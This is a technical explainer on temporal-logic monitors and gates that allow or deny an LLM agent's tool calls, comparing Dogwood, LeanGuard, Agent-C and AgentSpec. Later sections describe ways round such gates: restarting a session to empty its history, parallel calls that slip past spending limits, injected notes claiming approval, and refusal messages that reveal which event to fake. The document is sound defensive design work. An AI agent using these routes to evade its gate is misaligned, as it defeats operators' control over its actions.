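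The invoice rule in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) has the same form. A company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives, and a payment made months later still complies.

Such formulas are common. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 LTL formulas from real specifications, and 43 of the monitors could only output "not yet known" (a later passage in their paper gives the number as 44). If the trace is finite, the verdict is known when the session ends.

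### Rewriting the formula, or building an automaton first

One way to monitor a future-time formula is to rewrite it after each event into a formula for the rest of the trace. Writing p′ for the result of rewriting p with the current event, Roşu and Havelund's main rules are:

- An atomic proposition becomes *true* or *false*.
- X p becomes p.
- F p becomes p′ ∨ F p.
- G p becomes p′ ∧ G p.
- p U q becomes q′ ∨ (p′ ∧ (p U q)), and *weak until* works the same way.

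After a lookup, G(open → F close) simplifies to itself. After an opening, it becomes F close ∧ G(open → F close), where F close means that a close is still required. A close removes F close and leaves the original formula. If the formula becomes *true* or *false*, that is the verdict and the monitor can stop.

Alamdari and colleagues use this technique, known as progression, to monitor agents built on language models. In their system, a language model decides which atomic propositions are true at each step, and an ordinary program rewrites the formula.

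Rewriting can make the formula grow during the session, in the worst case to a size exponential in that of the original. It can also make the monitor report a violation late. Suppose one rule requires the agent to pay every invoice eventually, and another forbids payments after an account is closed. If an invoice arrives and the account then closes, the rewritten formula includes F pay ∧ G ¬pay. No continuation can satisfy this, so the three-valued verdict is already *false*. But a simplifier that uses only propositional logic treats F pay and G ¬pay as unrelated, so the monitor reports nothing until the session ends. To catch such cases at once, the monitor would have to check after every event whether the remaining formula can still be satisfied, which Roşu and Havelund describe as computationally very demanding.

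Bauer and colleagues avoid late verdicts by doing this work before the session starts. They build one automaton for the formula and one for its negation, and mark the states from which some continuation is acceptable. They then make both automata deterministic and run them side by side. The verdict is *false* once the formula's automaton reaches an unmarked state, *true* once the negation's automaton does, and *not yet known* until then. Finally, they merge equivalent states to get the smallest possible deterministic monitor.

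In the worst case, the monitor's size is doubly exponential in the size of the formula. But for the 54 of Bauer and colleagues' example formulas that could produce a verdict, the number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula. Their implementation can also avoid building the deterministic automaton by tracking the states that the nondeterministic ones could be in.

### The same rule in both directions

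Despite these difficulties, a future-time monitor can catch violations of a precondition rule on time. For ¬refund W auth, the monitor needs three states. It starts with the verdict unknown, then moves permanently to *true* if an authentication comes first or to *false* if a refund does. It therefore detects a violation as soon as the unauthenticated refund occurs, just as a past-time monitor does.

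Bauer and colleagues obtain the same three states for ¬spawn U init, which forbids a C++ program from starting a thread before it has finished initializing. Their formula uses the strong until, but the weak until would give an identical monitor, because no finite trace can show that *init* will never happen. Participants in the user studies commonly confused the two operators, but that mistake makes no difference to this monitor until the session ends.

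The single-use rule shows what does differ. Its future form is A ∧ B, where A is ¬transfer W approve and B is G(transfer → ¬X¬A). The table compares the two forms on the same six events.

| Event | Past form at this event | Future form after rewriting | Three-valued verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: approve | true | B | not yet known |
| 1: lookup | true | B | not yet known |
| 2: transfer | true | A ∧ B | not yet known |
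| 3: transfer | false | *false* | false |
| 4: approve | true | *false* | false |
| 5: transfer | true | *false* | false |

Before the violation, the future form alternates between two formulas: A ∧ B when there is no unused approval, and B when there is one. It therefore carries the same information as the past monitor's single bit, and both monitors detect the violation at the same event. A gate could use the future form by treating "not yet known" as permission, because a call that breaks a rule of this kind immediately makes the verdict *false*.

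The past form gives a definite verdict at every event, even after a violation, so one pass over a log finds every unauthorized transfer, not just the first. Its monitor also follows directly from the formula, with one line of code per subformula, so nobody has to build an automaton or write a simplifier. These advantages make the monitor simpler to write and check, but they don't let it detect violations sooner.

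### Time windows

For a rule with a time window, the monitor must store timestamps as well as truth values. For O[0,5] approve, it stores the time of the latest approval as an eight-byte timestamp instead of a single bit. It doesn't need the earlier approvals, because if the latest is too old, they are too. *Since* with the same kind of window also needs one timestamp, which the monitor deletes when a cancelling event occurs.

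Monitoring a rule takes more memory if it sets a minimum age as well as a maximum. Suppose a transfer needs an approval between two and five minutes old, so that the manager has time to reconsider. If the manager gives approvals at minutes 0 and 3, a transfer at minute 4 satisfies the rule because the first approval is four minutes old. A monitor that kept only the latest approval would wrongly deny the transfer, because that approval is only one minute old. The monitor has to keep every approval less than two minutes old and the latest of the older ones. With at most one approval per second, that could be 121 timestamps, or 968 bytes. If there is a minimum age but no maximum, as in "the customer opened the account at least 24 hours ago", the monitor needs only the earliest timestamp.

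### Arguments

To check a rule that compares arguments, the monitor has to store their values. For ∀x. G(transfer(x) → O lookup(x)), it has to store the set of accounts the agent has looked up. MonPoly, the log checker that handled the consent and withdrawal rules, works this way. According to Basin and colleagues, it evaluates a formula starting with its smallest parts and keeps intermediate results in finite tables, which it updates at each step.

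The recurrences still apply, with sets in place of truth values. For ¬revoke(x) S approve(x), the new set contains the accounts approved at this event and those in the old set that this event doesn't revoke. After approve(A), approve(B) and revoke(A), the set is {B}, so a transfer to B satisfies the rule and a transfer to A violates it.

Memory use now depends on how many different account numbers appear in the session. Storing a thousand of them at four bytes each takes 4,000 bytes, and under a plain *once* the set never shrinks. This is still far less than the 12.5 megabytes needed to store one bit for every possible eight-digit number. In the worst case, MonPoly's memory use grows polynomially with the length of the trace.

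MonPoly also restricts the formulas it accepts, because every table has to be finite. It would reject ¬O lookup(x) on its own, since infinitely many values of x have never appeared in a lookup. It accepts transfer(x) ∧ ¬O lookup(x), because the transfer supplies the only value to check. This second formula is the negation of the rule, so when MonPoly reports the values that satisfy it, the output shows which account was involved in the violation. MonPoly allows future operators only with a time limit, and it delays the verdict until it has read enough of the trace. If the rule is that a manager must approve each published report within six days, it may have to wait six days.

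DejaVu is another first-order monitor, but it handles only past-time formulas. Kekatos and colleagues note that it uses binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which are compact graphs that represent Boolean functions, and that it supports time windows only through an extension. A BDD can represent a set by the binary codes of its members, and swapping its two outcomes makes it represent everything outside the set. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, DejaVu and MonPoly flagged exactly the same sessions among 483 recorded attacks, so the choice between them doesn't affect the verdicts for simple untimed rules.

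Some conditions don't produce a finite set to store. Suppose a payment must be at least as large as some earlier minimum quote:

∀a. G(pay(a) → O ∃b (quote(b) ∧ b ≤ a)).

After a quote of 100, every amount from 100 upwards satisfies the condition, so the monitor can't list them all. Here, moving the comparison outside *once* gives an equivalent condition, ∃b (O quote(b) ∧ b ≤ a), which only requires the monitor to store the quotes.

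This kind of rewriting is not always possible. *Temporal Mode-Checking for Runtime Monitoring of Privacy Policies* (Chowdhury, Jia and colleagues, 2014) reports that a monitor cannot store all the intermediate results for several requirements of two American privacy laws, HIPAA for health data and GLBA for financial data. The paper's monitor analyses a formula in advance to find the parts for which it can keep tables, and evaluates the rest by searching the stored log. On synthetic logs, it was at best 2.5 to 6.5 times as fast as a search-only method for HIPAA and 1.5 times as fast for GLBA. A speedup is not guaranteed, because the monitor sometimes builds tables that it never uses.

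### Counts and totals

A monitor that keeps a count or sum over a time window generally has to store the events in that window, so that it can subtract each one from the total when it becomes too old. A fixed limit can reduce how much it stores. For example, to enforce "at most three transfers in five minutes", the monitor needs only the times of the last three transfers. If the oldest of them is still within the window, a new transfer would be the fourth.

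Enforcing a limit on the total amount withdrawn in the last 30 days requires storing the time and amount of each withdrawal, which takes 640 bytes for 40 withdrawals. If timestamps record only the day, as in Basin and colleagues' example, 30 daily totals are enough and take 240 bytes, however many withdrawals there are. A total for the whole session requires only one running sum.

The table lists these figures, which are based on eight bytes for a time or an amount and four for an account number. They exclude data structure overhead.

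| Rule | Stored between events | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One transfer per approval | whether there is an unused approval | 1 bit |
| Approval at most five minutes old | time of the latest approval | 8 bytes |
| Approval two to five minutes old, one approval per second | 121 approval times | 968 bytes |
| Transfer only to an account already looked up, 1,000 accounts | account numbers | 4,000 bytes |
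| At most three transfers in five minutes | times of the last three transfers | 24 bytes |
| At most $10,000 in 30 days, 40 withdrawals | times and amounts | 640 bytes |

For a single session, all of this takes little time and memory, and even the naive method would be practical. Re-evaluating fifty single-use rules over a 200-event trace takes about 60,000 updates per event. Efficient storage matters more when a rule covers months of a customer's history or when one monitor serves all of a company's sessions. In one case study with Google, researchers checked logs with over 26 billion events by splitting them into slices and running MonPoly on each slice.

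## Deciding a tool call before it runs

A gate is a component between the agent and its tools that uses the monitor's verdict to allow or deny a call. It gets the verdict before the tool runs by treating the pending call as the next event in the trace.

### The gate's procedure

The gate treats the call as if it had already happened and computes new values, *now*, from the monitor's stored values, *old*. It keeps the new values only if it allows the call.

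```
for each call c that the agent proposes:
    e ← the event for c
    compute now from old and e
    if every rule is true in now:
        copy now to old
        run the tool
        process its response or error as a new event
    else:
        discard now
        process the event "c refused"
        return the reason to the agent
```

Dogwood, a rule language that AWS open-sourced in August 2026, adds this step to the engine for Cedar, an older policy language whose rules consider only the current request. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates each temporal condition on the event history, then passes the result to Cedar as an extra field.

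AWS's *Temporal policies* also describes a log-only mode, in which the engine records what it would decide but blocks nothing. A log-only trial can show fewer denials than enforcement would. Suppose a transfer requires an earlier history request, which requires an earlier balance lookup, and the agent skips the lookup. Under enforcement, the engine blocks the history request and then the transfer. In log-only mode, the history request goes ahead, so the transfer meets its condition and the log shows only one violation.

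### Why refusing the call is always enough

The gate can always refuse a tool call without breaking a precondition rule G(act → α), where α is a past condition. Suppose the trace so far satisfies the rule and the agent requests *act* while α is false. If the gate refuses and records nothing, the trace is unchanged and still satisfies the rule. If the gate records the refusal as a separate kind of event, *act* is false at that position, so the implication is true there. The same holds for any number of precondition rules at once, because each is true wherever its guarded action is absent.

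Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism can enforce only safety properties if it just observes a program's steps and stops the program before a step that would break the policy. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which is the precondition rule G(send → ¬O read).

Schneider's mechanism ends the program, whereas an agent continues after a refusal. He pointed out that some safety properties don't allow a program to continue, such as a limit on how many steps a user may wait for a resource. Once a wait has reached the limit, stopping the program obeys the limit, but letting it take a different step may not. Precondition rules always allow the agent to continue, since any step other than the guarded action satisfies them.

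Not every safety property is enforceable, even by stopping the program. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), distinguish actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units. The mechanism can't prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed, so the policy is enforceable.
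- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks the policy still holds. The fourth tick breaks it, and no mechanism can refuse a tick.

The gate must therefore be able to block the guarded action, but it only needs to observe the witness, the cancelling events and the clock. It can enforce an approval's expiry by refusing late transfers. If managers revoke approvals in a separate system, the gate can't enforce G(revoke → O approve) because it can't block a revocation.

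A gate that refused every call would also satisfy every precondition rule. Basin and colleagues exclude such a gate with a second requirement, transparency, which means the mechanism must not stop executions that comply with the policy. A gate that evaluates the rule itself, rather than a stricter approximation, meets both requirements.

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes edit automata, monitors that can suppress a program's actions and also insert actions on its behalf. A gate that can insert actions could look up an order itself before a refund. This might help the agent finish its task, but a gate can enforce a precondition rule just by refusing calls.

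### Decisions from recorded behaviour before language models

The reputation systems that Krukow and colleagues described in 2005, the source of the Chinese Wall condition, already made decisions this way. These systems guarantee that if someone gains access to a resource at time t, their behaviour up to t satisfies the requirement for that resource.

One of their policies lets an unknown program use the network only if it has behaved like a browser so far:

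¬O modify ∧ ¬O subprocess ∧ H ∀x(open(x) → O create(x)).

The program may use the network only if it has never modified a file or started another process, and has opened only files that it had already created. After create(a), open(a), it may use the network. If it then opens the system's password file, which it didn't create, it permanently loses network access.

Krukow and colleagues' histories also allow for results that arrive late. Each position holds everything known about one transaction, and a late result is added to the position for its transaction. Suppose a buyer deals only with sellers who have never failed to confirm a payment in time, a condition written ¬O timeout. On the history {pay}, {pay, confirm}, the condition is true. If the first payment then times out, the history becomes {pay, timeout}, {pay, confirm}, and the condition is false at both positions. A program that stores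 truth values must recompute them from the changed position onwards. Their algorithm therefore keeps the values for every transaction from the first unfinished one onwards.

A gate avoids this work if it appends each result as a new event, as AWS does, because earlier positions then never change. A gate can also safely fill in the result of an existing event, as Kamath and colleagues' runtime does, if calls run one at a time, because then only the latest event changes.

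### When a call matches its own condition

As with the rule against second refunds, a condition about earlier calls to the same tool may match the pending call itself. AWS's documentation gives the example of a cool-down rule that forbids a transfer if another took place within the last minute. Written on request events, the rule is

G(transfer → ¬O[0,1] transfer).

This rule forbids every transfer, including the first, because the engine counts the pending request as one made in the last minute. AWS's working version checks for a *response* in the last minute instead, and the pending call doesn't have one yet.

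Adding *previous* doesn't fix this, because the minute would then run back from the preceding event, the same mistake as in the first draft of the five-minute approval rule. It works better to count transfer requests and forbid the call if there has been more than one in the last minute, including the pending one.

The response version and the count version differ in several cases. The table gives their verdicts on the last request, with times in seconds.

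| Transfer events | No response in the last minute | At most one request in the last minute |
|---|---|---|
| request at 0 | allow | allow |
| request at 0, response at 2, request at 30 | deny | deny |
| request at 0, response at 2, request at 61 | deny | allow |
| request at 0, tool error at 2, request at 30 | allow | deny |
| request at 0, request at 1 | allow | deny |

The third row depends on whether the minute runs from the request or the response, and the fourth on whether a failed transfer should start a cool-down. The rule's owner could reasonably choose either option in each case. In the last row, however, the response version allows two transfers one second apart, which a cool-down should prevent.

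### What the trace records about a refused call

A refused call should leave a record, but not the same record as a call that went ahead. Suppose a transfer needs both an authenticated customer and an unused approval, and the events are

approve, transfer (refused), auth, transfer.

The gate refuses the first transfer because nobody has authenticated. If it recorded that attempt as an ordinary transfer, the attempt would use up the approval, and the gate would then wrongly refuse the second transfer. The procedure therefore discards *now* after a refusal.

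A cool-down shows the same problem. If refused requests counted, an agent that retried every 30 seconds would never make another transfer, because each refused attempt would restart the one-minute wait. Counting a refused call as a witness causes the opposite error, because an agent could request a balance lookup, be refused, and still make the transfer that required the lookup.

AWS's engine avoids these errors because it records refusals as *error* events, which conditions on requests and responses don't match. A rule can still refer to refusals explicitly. One of AWS's examples forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine refuses a balance lookup, on the assumption that a refused call may be a warning sign.

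But an *error* can also mean that an allowed tool failed, so a balance lookup that times out, followed by a transfer, would trigger the same rule even though the agent attempted nothing forbidden. A system that needs rules about refusals should record *refused* and *failed* as different events.

### Requested, completed or successful

AWS's documentation includes two almost identical rules that allow one tool only after another. One accepts a *request* for the earlier tool as the witness, and the other requires a *response*. They differ when the agent makes the second call before the first has finished:

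auth requested, refund requested, auth failed.

A rule that accepts the request as a witness allows this refund before the authentication fails, so the rule should use the response as the witness instead.

Even a response may not be enough, because a tool can run correctly and return "no". In AWS's example of a share sale, the rule requires a completed approval call whose output field *approved* is true and whose stock and number of shares match those in the sale. Without the condition on the output, a manager's refusal would count as approval.

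It is generally safer to count events that give permission as late as possible and events that remove it as early as possible. If a transfer uses up an approval, for example, the approval should stop counting when the gate allows the transfer, not when the transfer completes. Counting permission late can cause unnecessary refusals. AWS advises waiting for a response before making a call that depends on it, because the response may not yet be in the history. Such a refusal is easy to correct by trying again, but a second transfer on one approval may not be reversible.

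### Calls that run at the same time

InfoQ reports an example from AWS's announcement in which this timing determines whether a spending limit works. An agent with a $5,000 limit requests three transfers of $2,000 before any has finished. The table compares a rule that adds up responses with one that adds up requests, including the pending one.

| Event | Sum of responses | Verdict | Sum of requests | Verdict |
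|---|---|---|---|---|
| First request | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second request | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third request | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The first rule allows transfers of $6,000 in total. Adding the pending amount to the completed total wouldn't help, since the result would be $2,000 each time.

AWS's rule for single-use approvals has the same weakness because it counts only completed transfers. If an agent requests two transfers at once after one approval, both satisfy the condition. The formula G(transfer → Y(¬transfer S approve)), where *transfer* means an allowed request, denies the second.

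The system by Sankar and colleagues records a reservation after it allows a call and before it runs the tool. It later records the outcome as success, failure or unknown. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists.

Reservations also help with a drawback of counting requests. If the second of the $2,000 transfers fails, only $2,000 has moved, but a gate that sums requests still counts the failed $2,000 and denies a third transfer. A gate that tracks outcomes can release the reserved amount after a definite failure and then allow the third transfer. If the outcome is unknown, as after a lost connection, the money may have moved. In that case, Sankar and colleagues' system keeps the reservation, including any quota it used, and doesn't retry the call automatically.

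The gate must also check the history and record the reservation as one indivisible step. Suppose two copies of the gate share a history with $2,000 reserved, and each receives a request to transfer another $2,000. If both read the history before either writes to it, each calculates a total of $4,000 and allows the request, which brings the actual total to $6,000.

A stricter option is to allow only one unfinished call at a time. Sankar and colleagues include such a rule in their policies for one benchmark. As a past-time formula, with *dispatch* for an allowed call and *outcome* for its recorded result, it is

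G(dispatch → ¬Y(¬outcome S dispatch)).

This rule allows the sequence "dispatch, outcome, dispatch" but not "dispatch, dispatch". The agent therefore can't save time by making calls in parallel, and a call whose outcome stays unknown blocks every later call until somebody resolves it.

### When data is missing

A condition may depend on data that the gate can't read because a database is down or a field is missing. Treating a failed lookup as *false* looks cautious, but negation turns it into permission. Suppose a shop allows a refund if the customer isn't flagged for fraud or if a manager has approved it:

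G(refund → (¬flagged ∨ O approve)).

The table compares three ways to handle a missing value for *flagged*.

| flagged | O approve | Missing counts as false | Missing counts as unknown | Any error denies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | deny | deny | deny |
| missing | false | allow | deny | deny |
| missing | true | allow | allow | deny |

With the first method, an outage of the fraud database lets unapproved refunds through. With the second, the gate allows a call only if the condition is true whatever the missing value is. Sankar and colleagues chose the third, which keeps errors separate from *false* and allows an action only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without error. This refuses some calls that would have been safe, but it is simpler to implement and makes the fault visible.

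Missing data can also affect later decisions. If the record doesn't show whether a past event was a revocation, "¬revoke S approve" stays unknown until the next definite approval or revocation. Unknown values can be harder to resolve with *Once*. If the record doesn't show whether an earlier call modified an order, ¬Y O modify stays unknown until there is a definite modification. The gate won't allow one while the value is unknown, so a person has to correct the record.

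The effect of a call can also be unknown. Schneider warned that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of *send* includes every way to send one, and some ways may be hard to find. For example, an agent's general shell command could send a file, delete it or do nothing. Sankar and colleagues' system refuses such commands when it can't determine their effect.

Changing a rule creates a similar problem, because the stored history may lack what the new rule needs. AWS's engine ends active sessions when someone adds or updates a temporal policy. The next request in an old session fails with an error, and the agent has to start a new session with an empty history.

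### Records that the agent cannot write

The verdict is only as reliable as the recorded events it is based on. If an attacker hides a note in a product description saying that the customer has approved an exchange, the agent may treat the note as true, but the gate must not record an approval.

In Sankar and colleagues' system, the host program builds the record from the shop's database and its own log of earlier calls. The agent can propose calls but can't write rules or approvals, and text in a tool's output never counts as evidence. A customer's confirmation is valid only for one action with the exact arguments confirmed. For example, confirming an exchange that charges the price difference to the original card doesn't cover the same exchange charged to an attacker's gift card.

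Deciding whether a customer's message counts as confirmation remains a weak point. A customer who writes "yes, that looks right" may be agreeing to the exchange or only to the description of the item. Sankar and colleagues' proofs don't cover this step. In their experiments, they used a separate language model in place of a trusted confirmation screen, and they acknowledge that the model's errors could produce false evidence of consent.

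Arguments need similar care, because the agent writes a call's inputs and the tool writes its outputs. AWS's rule for transfers to known accounts compares the destination with the account number that an earlier lookup *returned*. If the rule used the number that the agent had *entered* in an earlier call, an invented account could pass as long as the tool accepted the number and responded normally, for example with "no transactions found".

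The gate also has to receive every relevant call, and the agent must not be able to alter the gate's stored state. Schneider stated both assumptions for his mechanism. For Dogwood, InfoQ lists further requirements, including trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separate histories for different customers of a service. Otherwise, the gate could accept an expired approval because its timestamp is false, or one that was already used because a log entry was lost.

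### A new session with an empty history

AWS's engine evaluates temporal rules separately for each session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. A caller who changes the identifier therefore starts with an empty history. AWS warns that its rate limits are not a security control against a caller who does this on purpose.

The effect depends on the form of the rule:

| Rule | Verdict after a restart |
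|---|---|
| Refund only after authentication | deny until the customer authenticates again |
| One transfer per approval | deny until there is a new approval |
| At most one modification | allow another modification |
| At most $5,000 in transfers | allow another $5,000 |
| No audit after preparing the accounts | allow the audit |

When the history is empty, a rule that requires an earlier event denies the action, while a rule that requires something not to have happened, or sets a limit, allows it. Restarting a session empties the history, so it is mostly an inconvenience under the first two rules but a way around the other three.

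Krukow and colleagues treat a stranger's empty history as a single transaction in which nothing has happened yet, so a new seller satisfies ¬O timeout, just as a seller with a long and perfect record does. They call this convention arbitrary and let each participant decide how to treat strangers. A buyer who wants positive evidence can require O confirm ∧ ¬O timeout, which a new seller doesn't satisfy.

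For agents, it is usually better to keep the history with whatever the rule protects. A limit on modifications applies to the order, and a limit on transfers applies to the account, so their histories should outlast the session. If a rule concerns only a single session, the trusted runtime, not the agent, should choose the session identifier.

### Telling the agent what is missing

A failed past condition usually shows what the agent should do next. If "O auth" is false, the missing event is an authentication. For a longer condition, the gate can work through the parts. If an "and" is false, the gate reports every false part, and if an "or" is false, it offers the parts as alternatives.

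A *since* formula can be false for two reasons, which call for different messages. "¬revoke S approve" is false if nobody has ever approved the transfer or if somebody revoked the latest approval. The single bit that the monitor stores for *since* doesn't distinguish these cases, but the gate can also store "O approve", or search the log after a refusal, when speed matters less.

| Failed condition | What the log shows | Message to the agent |
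|---|---|---|
| O auth | no authentication | Authenticate the customer first. |
| ¬revoke S approve | no approval | Ask a manager to approve this transfer. |
| ¬revoke S approve | approval at 10:02, revocation at 10:05 | The manager revoked the approval at 10:05. Ask for a new one. |
| O[0,5] approve | approval six minutes ago | The approval has expired. Ask for a new one. |
| ¬Y O modify | modification at 09:40 | You have already modified this order. Do not try again. |

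Unlike the others, the last message should lead the agent to stop trying and tell the customer, because no later event can make ¬Y O modify true again. For a spending limit, the message can give the amount left. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent requests 70, the useful reply is that 40 remain.

Sankar and colleagues' system returns the names of the failed rules with a plain-English hint, such as a suggestion to ask the customer for confirmation. In their experiments, agents repeated fewer blocked calls with this feedback than when the system only refused the call. The formal policy determines which rules failed, but nobody has verified the wording of the hint, so a badly written one could lead the agent to try to bring about the wrong event.

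A manipulated agent can also learn from a precise message which event it would have to fake. If the agent can call a tool named "approve" itself, the reply "approval missing" may lead it to call that tool. The message is harmless only if the approval has to come from someone else.

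## Agent systems that enforce history rules, and what they measured

Several systems now put a gate between a language model and its tools, but only some have past operators in their rule languages. This section compares the languages by writing the same rule in each. The rule is "refund only after authentication", G(refund → O auth), with a harder version in which a logout cancels the authentication, G(refund → (¬logout S auth)).

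### Dogwood: once and since with a time limit

In Dogwood, AWS's language, a rule is a `permit` or a `forbid` for an action, and conditions on the history go in a block marked `temporal`. Suppose a shop's agent has tools named *find_user*, *refund* and *logout*, and that the lookup's result and the refund's arguments both include a customer number. In the syntax that AWS documents, the rule is:

```
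permit (
    principal,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___refund",
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"(the gateway's identifier)"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___find_user"::response{
        eventResource: resource,
        output.customerId: context.input.customerId
    }
};
```

"Formerly within 24h" is *once* with a time window. The rule permits the refund if a successful lookup in the last 24 hours returned the customer number that the refund request contains. A second, plain permit has to allow the lookup itself.

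To make a logout cancel the authentication, the author replaces the contents of the temporal block:

```
!AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___logout"::response{ eventResource: resource }
since within 24h AgentCore::Action::"ShopTarget___find_user"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    output.customerId: context.input.customerId
}
```

This is *since* with a time window that runs back 24 hours from the refund request. AWS lists no counterpart to *previous*, so rule authors can't mistakenly shift the window to an earlier event, as happened in the first draft of the five-minute approval rule.

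Dogwood's events are tool calls and their outcomes. If the customer logs out by clicking a button on the shop's website, the history contains no logout, so the rule still permits the refund. The shop would have to make logging out one of the agent's tools, or check the login status as ordinary data when the agent requests the refund.

Every temporal condition needs a window, which AWS limits to 24 hours. This limit is harmless for the refund rule, because a customer who authenticated yesterday can authenticate again. But it prevents the "at most one modification" rule from being fully enforced, since another modification is allowed once 24 hours have passed, even in the same session.

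AWS also allows at most 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy. A rule that requires four different earlier events before a refund therefore exceeds the limit for a single permit. Moving the fourth condition into a second permit would be wrong, because the refund would then have to satisfy only one of the two permits.

According to InfoQ, Dogwood's operators are macros over a subset of metric first-order temporal logic, which has both time windows and variables. The variables let a rule match the customer number across events, and they also make aggregates possible. One operator, `count_distinct_within`, counts distinct values instead of events, so a rule could use it to require approvals from two different managers.

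This expressive power makes policies harder to analyse. AWS says that machines can analyse Cedar, the older language that Dogwood extends, using automated reasoning. A Cedar decision depends on a single request, so an analysis tool can check whether a policy change would allow any request that the old policy denied. With temporal conditions, the tool would also have to consider every possible history. No algorithm can decide satisfiability for all of first-order logic. A restricted subset may be easier, but Cedar's analysis tools don't support Dogwood's temporal conditions. InfoQ reports that a policy set can't be formally analysed if it uses them, and that AWS built a separate language for this reason. Decision tables and lists of distinguishing traces are therefore more important for Dogwood rules than for plain Cedar rules.

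InfoQ also reports that evaluation time can depend on the length of the event log, which is not the case for the one-bit monitors for propositional rules. AWS's service records how many milliseconds each temporal evaluation takes, so a developer can measure the effect. The open-source interpreter is for exploring the language, not for production. AWS has since announced a Dogwood Local Engine and Strands Box, an agent sandbox that uses Dogwood.

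The hosted service's rules don't control requests from a gateway to an agent runtime in another AWS account or region. If a request passes through a developer's own infrastructure, that infrastructure has to forward a token that links the agent's actions, or AWS can't enforce the temporal rules beyond that point.

AWS plans to add liveness properties, but a gate that only refuses calls can't enforce them. *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by Hublet, Basin and Krstić, studies enforcers that can also cause actions, as these properties would require.

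### LeanGuard: past operators with a proof

The system by Sankar and colleagues, LeanGuard, has its policies written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also state and prove theorems. Its three temporal operators are PREVIOUS, ONCE and SINCE. With w for the time window, the condition on a refund is

ONCE w auth,

and the version that a logout can cancel is

SINCE w (¬logout) auth.

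The author attaches one of these conditions to the refund tool as a requirement. The atomic proposition *auth* is a Lean function, so it can check arguments, stored data and several past events. A scope can restrict the condition to events from the same conversation, person or resource.

Sankar and colleagues wanted to prove that their program evaluates these operators correctly. Lean already had a library for linear temporal logic, LeanLTL, whose *next*, *finally* (F) and *until* look forward. They therefore read each history from the newest event to the oldest, so that moving forward along the trace means moving into the past:

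| LeanGuard | Forward operator on the reversed history |
|---|---|
| PREVIOUS | strong *next* |
| ONCE | *finally* |
| SINCE | *until* |

This is the same reversal that turns a pure-past formula into a future-time formula of equal size. Suppose a customer authenticates and logs out, and the agent then requests a refund. The reversed history is refund, logout, auth, and the condition becomes "¬logout until auth". The refund is neither an authentication nor a logout, so the evaluation moves on to the logout, where it fails. If the middle event were a catalogue lookup, the evaluation would continue to the authentication and succeed.

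Each state of the reversed trace contains all the remaining history, not just one event, because a Lean function may need to examine several events. The trace ends with an empty history so that a session with no events also has a trace. Sankar and colleagues extended the library's traces to cover time windows and scopes, which go beyond ordinary LTLf.

They proved that, for every formula and every history, the program returns *true* exactly when the reversed trace satisfies the forward formula. They then extended the theorem to the complete decision, including permits, requirements, prohibitions and the rule that any error denies the call. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so tool calls don't wait for a proof. A theorem like this would rule out errors like the one in Havelund and Roşu's printed recurrence for weak since.

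The theorem doesn't cover mistakes in translating the shop's policy, and LeanGuard also requires authors who can read Lean. The policies for three customer-service domains have 45 rules for 43 tools in 583 lines. A language-model tool drafted the definitions, and people reviewed and corrected them.

### Before and after in Agent-C

Agent-C, the system by Kamath and colleagues, has named predicates instead of past operators. Their published rule for order lookups needs only small changes to cover refunds:

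```
before(
    refund(order_id=o), True,
    u: find_user(email=.*),
    state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(u) &&
    output(u) != "Error: user not found"
)
```

The four parts are the guarded action, a condition for when the rule applies, the witness, and a condition the witness must meet. Here the lookup must have found a user, and that user must own the order. *Before* requires at least one such call earlier in the trace, so it works like *once* for earlier events.

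It has no way to specify an event that cancels an earlier one. A rule's author could instead add a state check, such as whether the customer is logged in now, but then the shop's database has to track logouts. State checks also let a rule use facts that never appeared in the agent's earlier calls.

Agent-C also differs in when it checks a call. With an open-weight model, whose internal probabilities are available to the program running it, the check is part of generating the text:

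1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments, and Agent-C checks the type of each argument.
2. Agent-C reads the relevant data and adds the proposed call to the trace.
3. It translates the trace and the rules into a first-order formula and passes this to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula.
4. If the solver doesn't find the call compliant, Agent-C discards the text back to the tool's name, and the model tries again.

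After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error that the model can read at its next step. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities, so for their models Agent-C discards the whole output and resends the prompt.

The agent can therefore make a permitted call without first receiving a denial. But for a plain "once" rule, a solver needs far more computation than a monitor that stores one bit. A solver is easier to justify for rules that combine several arguments and facts from the database.

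### Rules without temporal operators

*Customizable Runtime Enforcement for Safe and Reliable LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentSpec, whose rules have a trigger, a condition and a response. For the refund rule, the trigger is a refund request, the condition is that nobody has authenticated, and the response could be to stop the call, ask the user for confirmation or make the model reconsider its plan. This gives rule writers more choice than a plain denial, but the code for the condition has to determine what happened earlier. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec also can't express properties of the data that tools read or change.

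A gate can also check a future-time formula on each prefix of the trace, meaning the events up to and including the pending call. This works for ¬refund W auth, which stays true until an unauthenticated refund. It fails with the strong until, because ¬refund U auth is false on every prefix without an authentication, so the gate would refuse even a catalogue lookup at the start of the session. An obligation such as G(open → F close) causes a similar problem. The prefix that ends with *open* violates it under finite-trace semantics, so the gate would never let the agent open a file. A system that accepts such formulas has to postpone the check on obligations until the session ends, or use the three-valued verdict.

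Regular expressions are another option. With *a* for an authentication, *r* for a refund, *l* for a logout and *x* for any other event, the traces that satisfy the simple rule are those that match

```
[^r]*(a.*)?
```

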